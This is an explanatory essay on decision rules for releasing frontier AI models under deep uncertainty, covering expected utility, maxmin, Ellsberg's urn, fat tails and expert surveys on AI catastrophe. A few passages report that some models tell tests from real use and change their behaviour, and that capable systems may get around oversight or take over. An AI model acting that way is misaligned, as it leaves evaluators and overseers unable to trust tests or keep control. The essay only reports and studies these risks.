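# Robust decision rules for releasing and scaling frontier AI models

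## Release decisions and three kinds of uncertainty

A robust decision rule is a method for choosing among options without fully trusting any single estimate of the probabilities. Control engineers and economists developed most of these rules for other problems, and researchers have only recently tried them on artificial intelligence. Developers of AI models must choose whether to train, release, restrict or hold back a model while experts disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe. The ordinary approach is to make one best estimate of that probability, weigh the expected damage against the benefits, and act. Someone using a robust rule looks instead for an option that still does tolerably well if the estimate is wrong. Which approach is better depends a good deal on what is uncertain and whether the decision can be undone.

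### The decisions and who makes them

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Lawmakers need a measurable definition, so California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines it as a foundation model (one that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and a state agency must reconsider the definition every year. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one where a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

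The earliest decision is whether to continue a training run. Pre-training, in which a model learns its broad base of information, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. A developer can stop a run and resume it from a saved copy, so the main drawbacks of a pause are delay and idle hardware. A model that seems safe at the end of pre-training may not remain so, because recent gains in capability have come increasingly from later refinement and from giving finished models more computation for each problem.

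Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before any outsider has access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on external releases, and cites research suggesting that internal governance of these decisions may be largely absent. California's law partly covers this gap. It doesn't count internal use as deployment, but it requires large developers to describe how they review their safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

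A developer can give limited access to a model, either to vetted partners or to a gradually widening public, or it can release the model fully. A full release can be hosted, which means users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. It can also be open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run or alter the model themselves.

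An unplanned suspension of two Anthropic models in 2026 showed how far hosted access is reversible. On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners in cyber defence. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

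An open-weight release is the hardest release decision to reverse. Developers lose control of the weights when they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), and users can strip out the built-in safeguards by further training (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Hosted access is easier to withdraw, but withdrawal ends only future use. It does not retrieve a working exploit that a user has already obtained, or outputs that a competitor has saved to train another model. Even keeping a model in-house does not fully contain it, since thieves may copy its weights.

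The developer usually makes all of these choices under a safety framework (its own published rules on testing, safeguards and when to stop). In the United States, the federal government now also has considerable influence, though the terms are unclear. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary scheme. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models the scheme covers, and developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

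Practice looked different within weeks. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, the administration had still not published its framework, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. So a company and a state may both use a rule for release decisions, and they may weigh the harm of a catastrophe differently.

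### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, the economists Hansen and Sargent distinguish three kinds of uncertainty by which part of a probability calculation the decision-maker doubts. They define risks as "unknown outcomes with known probabilities", ambiguities as "unknown weights to assign to alternative probability models", and misspecifications as "unknown ways in which a model provides flawed probabilities".

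The formula for expected value shows where each one sits. Let θ label a probability model, and let ℓ(x | θ, a) be the probability which that model gives to outcome x if the decision-maker takes option a. Let π(θ) be the weight on the model, and u(a, x) the value of ending up with x after choosing a. Then

expected value of a = Σ_θ π(θ) × [ Σ_x ℓ(x | θ, a) × u(a, x) ]

The inner sum accounts for risk by averaging over outcomes, taking one model's probabilities as correct. Ambiguity is doubt about π, the weights in the outer sum. Misspecification is doubt about ℓ for every model on the list. An ordinary expected-value calculation requires full confidence in both π and ℓ.

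Risk is the easiest of the three kinds of uncertainty to handle. Suppose that the filter on a hosted model has missed one in every thousand harmful requests over a long record, and that future requests resemble past ones. The operator should then expect about ten misses in the next 10,000 harmful requests. The operator can't predict which ten the filter will miss, but can plan for that number, much as an insurer plans for fires.

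The possibility that developers lose control of a model is an example of ambiguity. One group of experts may assume that human oversight catches nearly every dangerous action, while another assumes that capable systems learn to get around it. Each assumption yields a definite probability of catastrophe, but there is no agreed weight for each. A long record of similar cases would provide these weights. However, Ziosi and colleagues point out that relevant historical data on loss of control do not exist, and that analysts may have to fall back on expert judgement, whose limits for frontier AI remain underexplored.

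Misspecification is a worse problem because careful weighting does not fix it. Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave after release, but some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for Bengio's report. If optimists and pessimists both base their estimates on such a model's test results, both may be wrong in the same direction. Averaging their estimates, or even taking the higher one, does not remove the shared error.

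In the 2023 journal version of their work, published under the same title, Hansen and Sargent borrow an older gambling analogy from decision theory. A correct model is like a roulette wheel with known odds. Weighting rival models is like betting on a horse race, where each bettor has personal odds. Misspecification is like a roulette wheel with unknown odds.

### Ignorance

All of this assumes a list of possible outcomes. Under ignorance, that list is incomplete, so something can happen that nobody has described and to which no model gives a probability. Ignorance is mathematically distinct from misspecification, though the two are easily confused. Hansen and Sargent account for the possibility that a model is wrong by shifting its probabilities among outcomes already in the model. Their calculation therefore leaves out any kind of harm that isn't on the list, however much the decision-maker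 distrusts the model.

AI comes close to this condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds substantial uncertainty about which new capabilities will emerge by 2030, and a developer cannot estimate how likely people are to misuse a capability it has not thought of. The California statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, which excludes unforeseen risks, probably unavoidably. A catch-all entry for "other catastrophes" includes unlisted harms in the calculation, but somebody must then choose its probability with almost no evidence. It is probably more practical to prefer decisions that someone can still reverse when something unforeseen happens.

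None of these doubts is by itself a reason to do nothing. Hansen and Sargent criticize the "misplaced wisdom" in policy circles that admitting uncertainty should lead to passivity. The first trade-off they describe is between relying on best guesses, which ignores bad possibilities that deserve some weight, and planning only for those possibilities, which can produce extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions. The second is between waiting to learn more and acting now, because waiting can do so much harm that some immediate action is prudent. They were writing about economic policy, but a developer with a finished model whose dangers are still disputed faces both trade-offs.

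### An invented release decision

A small example lets us compare decision rules on the same problem. All its numbers are illustrative, and none comes from a real model, company or survey of experts.

A developer has finished training a model and has three options. Full release is worth 100 units, staged release (limited, monitored access that widens as evidence comes in) is worth 60, and holding the model back is worth 0. A catastrophe costs 50,000 units, or 500 times the value of a full release. Its probability is p under full release, p/10 under staged release and 0 under holding. The expected values are therefore:

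- full release: 100 − 50,000p
- staged release: 60 − (p/10) × 50,000 = 60 − 5,000p
- holding: 0

Full release beats staged release as long as 100 − 50,000p is greater than 60 − 5,000p. That reduces to 40 > 45,000p, or p below about 0.00089, roughly one chance in 1,125. Staged release beats holding as long as 60 is greater than 5,000p, which means p below 0.012, or one chance in 83. So full release is best below 0.00089, staged release is best from there up to 0.012, and holding is best above 0.012. One value of p from each range shows how quickly the stakes grow:

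| p | Full release | Staged release | Holding | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 75 | 57.5 | 0 | Full release |
| 0.005 | −150 | 35 | 0 | Staged release |
| 0.02 | −900 | −40 | 0 | Holding |

If the catastrophe costs a tenth as much, both limits rise tenfold, to 0.0089 and 0.12. A company that counts only a tenth of the damage, because it could never pay the full amount, would therefore release fully at some probabilities where a government counting all of the damage would allow only staged release.

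The result depends even more on the assumption that staging cuts the probability tenfold. This reduction represents the combined effect of vetting users, monitoring their activity and being able to shut off access. If staging only halved the probability, staged release would be best only for p between 0.0016 and 0.0024. If staging cut the probability by less than 40 per cent, staged release would not be the best choice at any p.

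The example also treats holding the model as free of danger, but internal use and theft still pose risks, and holding may have other downsides if a less careful rival releases a similar model. It assigns staged release a fixed value, although much of the appeal of staging is that the developer can learn from it and then choose again.

When p is known, the problem is one of risk, and the developer can settle it by arithmetic. Suppose instead that one group of experts defends a model in which p is 0.0005 and another defends a model in which it is 0.02. Both groups know the payoffs and calculate correctly, so the first should want full release and the second should want the AI model held back. If the developer averages the two estimates, the decision depends on the weight it gives the higher one. A weight below about 2 per cent favours full release, one above about 59 per cent favours holding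 the model back, and anything in between favours staged release. The evidence does not determine that weight, and both groups may be relying on the same flawed tests. The developer therefore still needs a way to decide when the experts' estimates of p favour different choices.

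## Deciding with a single probability of catastrophe

The obvious way to settle the dispute is to combine the experts' estimates into one probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. Economists call this maximizing expected utility, where utility is an outcome's value to the person choosing. Defenders of this method mainly argue that anyone who chooses consistently already acts on some probability, so it is better to write that probability down, even if it is inaccurate, and improve it.

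### The case for one number

The most complete argument comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Savage started from choices and derived probabilities from them. He treated an option as a list of what would happen in each possible state of the world, and proposed conditions that a person's ranking of options should meet. In words, the main ones are:

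- The person can rank any two options, and the rankings never run in a circle.
- If two options have the same result in some states, those states make no difference to the choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- A better outcome is better whichever state occurs.
- Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.

Savage proved that, given a few more technical conditions, such a person chooses as if they had a single probability distribution and maximized expected utility.

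Each condition is plausible for everyday choices, but some are harder to accept for catastrophes. A hundred units of profit are worth little in a world that has just collapsed, so the value of an outcome seems to depend on the state. Economists can treat "profit after a collapse" as a separate outcome, but the theorem then requires people to rank bizarre options, such as getting profit after a collapse in states where nothing collapsed. Requiring people to rank every option is also a strong demand. A developer who has no idea whether p is 0.0005 or 0.02 may have to choose between releasing and holding without a settled ranking of the two.

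Savage's theorem doesn't determine which probability of catastrophe to use, even for someone who accepts all its conditions. A developer who puts the probability at 0.0005 and one who puts it at 0.02 can both satisfy them.

The Dutch book argument reaches a similar conclusion through betting. Suppose a forecaster thinks $5 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens, and $90 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can buy both tickets from the forecaster for $95 and collect $100 whatever happens. The forecaster can prevent this only by choosing prices that add up to $100, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one.

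The argument assumes that the forecaster will buy or sell at each stated price. A more cautious forecaster might think that p is between 0.0005 and 0.02, and so buy the catastrophe ticket for 5 cents or less, sell it for $2 or more, and refuse to trade in between. For the other ticket, the limits are $98 and $99.95. A bookmaker who buys both tickets from this forecaster pays at least $101.95 for a certain $100, and one who sells both receives at most $98.05 and owes $100. Neither trade guarantees the bookmaker a profit, so the forecaster avoids the Dutch book without having a single probability.

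### Can a decision-maker refuse to have a probability?

Phillips-Robins (2022) applies these arguments to government policy in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, which proposes changes to Circular A-4, the guidance on cost-benefit analysis for US federal agencies. The paper rejects the idea of "deep uncertainty", in which nobody can put a number on a probability. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King place pandemics, nuclear annihilation and "our subjection to robots" in this category. If they are right, an agency can't do a cost-benefit analysis of these risks and might turn instead to the precautionary principle, which in most versions means acting aggressively against extreme threats even when their probability is unknown.

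Phillips-Robins admits that many commentators find it far-fetched that a rational person must take one side of every bet. The natural response to a bet on some outlandish event is to decline it. But the economist Milton Friedman argued that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event", because they have to act. A pedestrian can turn down a bet but must either cross the road or wait. An agency likewise must pick a policy, even if the policy is to do nothing, and its choice is an implicit bet on what will happen.

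Nobody can avoid choosing, but a single choice shows only that the chooser's probability lies within some range, which is less than Phillips-Robins needs. In the invented release decision, if an expected-value maximizer picks staged release, we can infer only that p is between about 0.00089 and 0.012.

A set of choices may not be consistent with any single probability. Suppose a developer judges each option by its lower expected value under the two models, which put p at 0.0005 and 0.02. It holds its AI model back, as though p were above 0.012. Someone then offers it a contract that costs 1 unit and pays 200 if a rival's equally dangerous model, already on full release, causes a catastrophe. At p = 0.0005 the contract loses 0.9 units on average, so the developer declines, as though p were below 0.005. Calling this pair of choices irrational requires Savage's conditions as well as Friedman's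 observation. Of these conditions, the sure-thing principle is the controversial one here, because many people violate it when they don't know the odds, as the economist Daniel Ellsberg's choice problems suggest.

Another objection is that a probability may be worthless even if someone can supply one. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that one could get a political scientist to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Phillips-Robins replies that biases distort intuition and precaution as badly as they distort probability estimates, so the remedy is to make better estimates. That is reasonable where forecasters get feedback, but they get hardly any for an event that has never happened and may happen only once.

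Phillips-Robins is more persuasive on the difficulty of doing without probabilities. Some supporters of precaution would apply it only to threats above a threshold of plausibility, but the threshold should presumably differ between threats. A 0.01 per cent risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001 per cent risk of a novel pathogen leaking from a laboratory might not. An agency needs numbers to set such thresholds, and once it has them it might as well use them in a cost-benefit analysis. Any rule that considers only "credible" models has the same problem, because somebody has to decide which models are credible.

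The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, offers a more modest defence of the method. It accepts that expected values are harder to use when nobody can specify the probabilities, but defends cost-benefit analysis as a disciplined way to reckon with the size of the loss. One can accept this without believing that everyone implicitly assigns a probability to catastrophe.

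### Expected utility in the economics of AI risk

The economist Charles Jones has worked out two examples of the method in detail. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), he calculates how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth.

In the simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption at rate g and carries a hazard δ, the yearly rate at which extinction arrives. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by having all of the growth and all of the danger arrive at once, after which consumption stays constant. With the utility of death set at zero, society chooses T to maximize

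e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption, so v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life from one more year of AI, and the right side is the growth from that year. Jones estimates that v is about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000 per person. As people get richer, v rises, and at some point the growth from another year of AI no longer justifies the risk to their lives.

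Jones sets growth at 10 per cent a year, a deliberately optimistic assumption about AI. If the hazard is 1 per cent, society should continue until v reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, this takes 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. If the hazard is 2 per cent, society should stop once v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, it should never start. The dividing line is a hazard of about 1.7 per cent (10 per cent divided by 6). Jones describes both hazards as "completely made up" and says our uncertainty surely includes both.

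Jones doesn't average the two hazards, but the model can be used to do so. With equal weights on 1 and 2 per cent, the best plan under logarithmic utility is to use AI for about seven and a half years, which carries roughly an 11 per cent chance of extinction. A planner who knew whether the hazard was 1 or 2 per cent would not choose this plan in either case.

The results also depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter γ. Logarithmic utility corresponds to γ = 1. If γ is 2, the best plan at a 1 per cent hazard shrinks from 40 years to four and a half, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Jones also built a richer model in which society faces a single, one-off risk when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting:

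| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lifespans double | Immediate infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds little. Longer lives matter much more because a lower death rate directly offsets extinction risk. People who agree that the risk is 10 per cent could therefore still disagree about whether to go ahead.

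In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development will continue and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 per cent over a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

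This calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending against catastrophes without appealing to the distant future. Using a single probability therefore doesn't have to lead to complacency, but the answer is again sensitive to which probability is used. Jones gets spending of 8.3 per cent of GDP with a starting risk of 0.5 per cent, and no spending with a starting risk of 0.1 per cent.

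To allow for uncertainty, Jones solved the model ten million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, although it was zero in a third of the runs. This average is only suggestive for a government, because the planner in each run knows how large the risk is and how well spending works, whereas a real government has to set its budget before it knows either. It should choose the budget that performs best on average across the runs, which needn't be 8.1 per cent.

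### How far the published estimates differ

Jones's hazards are illustrative, so a decision-maker who wanted an actual estimate would probably turn to surveys of experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists debated with superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the tournament's medians alongside its own survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) published the views of 11 of its members. The most recent figures, from May and June 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

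| Source | Respondents | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Karger and colleagues | AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 100 years in one version | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
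| Samotsvety | 11 forecasters | Misaligned AI takes over, barring an earlier catastrophe | 2100 | 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if rapid |

Samotsvety's figure is a pooled estimate and the rest are medians. The estimates differ partly because the questions covered different events. A takeover need not kill everyone, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is far short of extinction. Estimates vary even more when smaller disasters are included. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. For the much larger catastrophe in the table, the same panel's median for 2050 was 1 per cent under slow progress and 5 per cent under rapid progress.

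The estimate also depends on who is asked. Individual forecasts within Samotsvety ranged from 3 to 91.5 per cent, and the pooled estimate for all 11 members was 25 per cent. For the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, before joining the group, the pooled estimate was 14 per cent.

The wording of the question may also affect estimates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, and others about the same outcome from human inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Yet 51 per cent of those who answered the narrower question gave it more than a 10 per cent chance, compared with 47 per cent for the broader one. The gap is small enough to be chance, but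 if the answers were careful calculations, the figure for the narrower question should have been clearly lower.

Differences between the questions can't explain all of the disagreement. In the tournament, both groups forecast the same event by the same date, and the AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion didn't materially change either group's views. The forecasts date from 2022, so they don't reflect recent progress, but they still show that the participants weighed the evidence differently even after sharing it for months.

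The p in the release decision is the probability that one release causes a catastrophe, which none of these estimates measures. Converting them to p requires a guess about how many dangerous releases there will be. If the risk to 2100 is 3 per cent and comes from 100 equally dangerous releases, p is about 0.0003 for each, which favours full release at the payoffs in the example. If there are ten such releases, p is about 0.003, which favours staged release. The guess can therefore change the decision even when everyone accepts the survey.

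### Averaging across models

A defender of expected utility can accept this disagreement and still average across the models. In the release example, the value of each option falls linearly as p rises, so its expected value across several models depends only on the weighted mean of their probabilities.

Suppose the optimists lower their estimate of p to 0.0001, while the pessimists keep theirs at 0.02. With equal weights, the mean is 0.01005. Full release is then worth −402.5 units, staged release 9.75 and holding 0, so the developer should choose staged release. If the weights are 99 to 1 in favour of the optimists, the mean is about 0.0003. Full release is then worth about 85 units and staged release about 58.5, so full release is best.

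A developer who thinks that the optimists are as likely to be right as the pessimists would therefore reject full release just by averaging, without a special rule. As with the earlier pair of estimates, a weight of a few per cent on the pessimists' model is enough to rule it out. The optimists' exact number hardly matters, because lowering it tenfold again would reduce the mean with equal weights only from 0.01005 to 0.010005.

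The combined probability of catastrophe depends on the weight given to each model, and the evidence doesn't settle those weights. Equal weighting isn't neutral, because the result depends on how somebody has divided the competing views into models. If the optimists split their one model into two slightly different ones, equal weighting cuts the pessimists' share from a half to a third, although nobody has learned anything.

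The method of averaging can also matter. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a high outlier less influence than the ordinary mean. If the optimists' model has a weight of 90 per cent and the pessimists' 10 per cent, the ordinary mean is about 0.0021, which favours staged release. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 0.00017, which favours full release.

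The ordinary mean follows from the rules of probability if the weights are the probabilities that each model is correct. A geometric mean makes more sense for combining several people's noisy judgements of the same thing. Experts who disagree about whether human oversight will work look more like rival models, so the ordinary mean is probably the better choice for the release decision.

### When the tail dominates the average

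Averaging also causes problems if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, as the economist Martin Weitzman pointed out in 2009 in work on climate change. Extremes become rare very quickly in a thin-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, but remain likely enough to matter in a fat-tailed one, such as the death tolls of pandemics. Phillips-Robins gives the example of an estimated 5 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the tail is thin, there is little chance of more than about six degrees, but if it is fat, the chance of more than ten degrees is over 1 per cent.

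Under the assumptions of Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the expected loss from such a tail is infinite. As a simplified example, suppose that a disaster divides consumption by at least x with probability 1/x, so that consumption falls to half or less with probability 1/2, to a quarter or less with probability 1/4, and so on. If γ is 2, dividing consumption by x reduces utility by x − 1, so each further halving roughly doubles the harm. Because the probability halves at each step while the harm roughly doubles, every step adds about the same amount to the expected loss. There is no last step, so the total is infinite.

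In Weitzman's version, the fat tail comes from uncertainty about the model itself. Even if outcomes follow a thin-tailed bell curve, someone who has to estimate its width from limited data must average over many possible widths, and that average has a fat tail. The theorem is therefore a problem for anyone who hopes to deal with ambiguity by averaging, because the most alarming models may determine the result even if their weights are tiny.

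An infinite expected loss may give society no guidance, even though it seems to imply that society should spend almost everything it has on prevention. If every available policy leaves some of the fat tail in place, every policy has an infinite expected loss, and the calculation cannot rank them.

The usual reply is that losses have a limit. Extinction is the worst case, and treating it as infinitely bad is implausible, since people accept small risks of death in exchange for other things. Phillips-Robins accepts this reply but points out that the expected loss then depends heavily on where the limit is. In the simplified example, capping losses at a thousandfold fall in consumption gives an expected loss of about 6.9, and capping them at a millionfold fall doubles it to 13.8. Among other economists, William Nordhaus argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions, and Robert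 Pindyck argued that a thin-tailed risk can justify strict policies too if the damage is large enough.

Large but finite losses cause a related difficulty. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more, so avoiding even a one-in-a-million chance of it would be worth at least $600 million. Anyone who can invent a frightening enough story could then dominate the budget. Phillips-Robins answers that extraordinary claims deserve lower probabilities, and that on some plausible assumptions the probability should fall faster than the claimed stakes rise. Phillips-Robins defends putting numbers on everything, but still makes the significant concession that agencies should back up any calculation relying on tiny probabilities of enormous losses with a separate argument in words.

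The release example avoids infinite losses only because it fixes the loss from a catastrophe at 50,000 units. If that loss were 500,000 units, equal weights on the two models would favour holding the AI model back over a staged release.

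## Judging each option by a range of probabilities

A developer who can't settle on one probability of catastrophe can evaluate each option across a range of probabilities and compare the results. Economists have proposed several ways to make that comparison. Much of their work goes back to a thought experiment with coloured balls, in which many thoughtful people make choices that aren't consistent with any single probability.

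### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. A player chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
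| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People most often choose bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III. In both cases they take the bet with known odds. Bet I wins one time in three and bet IV two times in three. The chance of winning could be anything from zero to two in three for bet II, and from one in three to certainty for bet III.

No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the player's probabilities for red, black and yellow. Choosing bet I over bet II means r is greater than b. Choosing bet IV over bet III means b + y is greater than r + y, and subtracting y from both sides leaves b greater than r, which contradicts the first choice. Changing the prize or the player's taste for risk does not remove the contradiction, because all four bets have the same two possible payoffs and the player wants the better chance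 of the larger one.

The choices also break Savage's sure-thing principle. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. Since yellow makes no difference within either pair, a player who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

A simpler version uses two urns of 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black, and the other has red and black in an unknown proportion. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they would rather draw from the urn with known contents whichever colour they bet on. They can't consistently believe that red and black are both more likely to be drawn from that urn. Many will still choose the known urn when only 49 of its 100 balls win, so they will give up a little to know the odds.

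Ellsberg put these questions to colleagues and seminar audiences rather than running a controlled experiment, but laboratory studies later found the same pattern. He called what bothered people "ambiguity", which depends on how much information they have, how reliable it is and whether it is consistent. He expected ambiguity to be high where experts disagree widely, and one of his examples was the outcome of research and development.

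### Maxmin expected utility

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain these choices by supposing that the player has too little information to form a single probability distribution. The player considers a set of distributions and judges each bet by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. (The journal version, which economists usually cite, appeared in 1989.)

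Write V(a, θ) for the expected value of option a if probability model θ is correct. This is the inner sum in the formula for expected value given earlier. If C is the ambiguity set, the collection of models that the decision-maker takes seriously, the rule is to choose the option with the highest value of

min over θ in C of V(a, θ)

This rule no longer uses the weights π(θ). In the urn, the lowest chance of winning is one in three for bet I, zero for bet II, one in three for bet III and two in three for bet IV. The rule therefore picks bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III, as most people do. A cruder rule based only on the worst outcome could not explain these choices, because the worst outcome of every bet is winning nothing.

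Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, derive the formula from conditions on a person's preferences. Most of the conditions are standard. For example, the person can rank any two options and prefers an option that is better in every state. Two other conditions distinguish the theory.

*Certainty independence* is a weaker version of the usual independence condition. Suppose a player prefers bet f to bet g. A coin will now decide whether the player gets the chosen bet or a consolation prize h, whose value has nothing to do with the urn. The player should still prefer f. In symbols, for any α between 0 and 1 and any constant h,

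f is preferred to g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h is preferred to αg + (1 − α)h

The usual condition requires this for every h, including when h is another ambiguous bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the condition ignores hedging. An ambiguous h may cancel some of the ambiguity in g but not in f, which is a reason to change their ranking when each is mixed with h.

Under *uncertainty aversion*, a player who is indifferent between f and g considers a mixture of the two, which hedges between them, at least as good as either. For example, the lowest chance of winning is zero for both a bet on black and a bet on yellow. If a fair coin decides which bet the player gets, the chance of winning is exactly one in three, however many of the 60 balls are black. The player should therefore prefer the mixture to either bet. An expected-utility maximizer who was indifferent between the two bets would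 see no gain in mixing them.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person meets all their conditions exactly when they rank options by the lowest expected utility over some set C of probability models. As long as the person isn't indifferent between everything, their preferences determine C uniquely. The set includes every average of the models in it, but this doesn't change the worst case, because an average of two models can't give a lower expected utility than both of them. A developer who takes only p = 0.0001 and p = 0.02 seriously will therefore make the same choice as one who also considers every value in between.

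This theorem does not determine which models belong in C, just as Savage's theorem does not determine which probability to use. C describes how a person chooses, which may reflect temperament as well as evidence. A very cautious person with good information and a less cautious person with poor information could have the same C.

### Are the usual choices a mistake?

Savage defended his conditions as rules that people would want to follow once they had thought about them. Ellsberg therefore gave people time to reconsider after showing them the conflict. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu were among those who kept to the conditions, or said they would. Others broke them without regret. Savage himself broke them and stood by his choices, at least when Ellsberg last asked him. This is awkward for a theory defended by appeal to considered judgement, although people can reflect at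 length and still be wrong.

The statistician Howard Raiffa tended to make the usual choices himself, but he argued that they are a mistake. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet the player gets. Under package A, heads means bet I and tails means bet IV. Under package B, heads means bet II and tails means bet III. A player who prefers I to II and IV to III seems bound to prefer package A, which gives the better bet however the coin lands. But both packages have a one-in-two chance of paying $100, because each wins on exactly one side of the coin whether the ball is red, black or yellow.

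Someone who follows maxmin can reply that package B is worth more than its parts. Each additional black ball improves bet II and worsens bet III by the same amount, so combining the two removes the ambiguity, which is the hedging that Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions allow for. The reply is coherent, but its drawback is that once the coin has landed, the holder of package B would want to swap bet II for bet I, or bet III for bet IV, even though the coin has revealed nothing about the urn.

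Another objection is that such caution counts bad possibilities twice, since a best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg imagined a player replying that the estimate rests on very little evidence. The player would bet on it for pennies, but with more at stake would want to know how much a reasonable person might expect to lose. A cautious rule favours actions that do about equally well under all the plausible distributions. Ellsberg thought neither side's case was conclusive, and that nobody could simply dismiss the choices people usually make as irrational.

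That seems right for the urn, where being cautious means giving up very little. A player with no reason to expect more black balls than yellow loses nothing, on a best estimate, by betting on red, and loses little by preferring a known 49 per cent chance to an uncertain one estimated at 50 per cent. Holding the model back means giving up a benefit of 60 or 100 units, and a willingness to give up one ball in a hundred does not show that this much larger sacrifice is reasonable.

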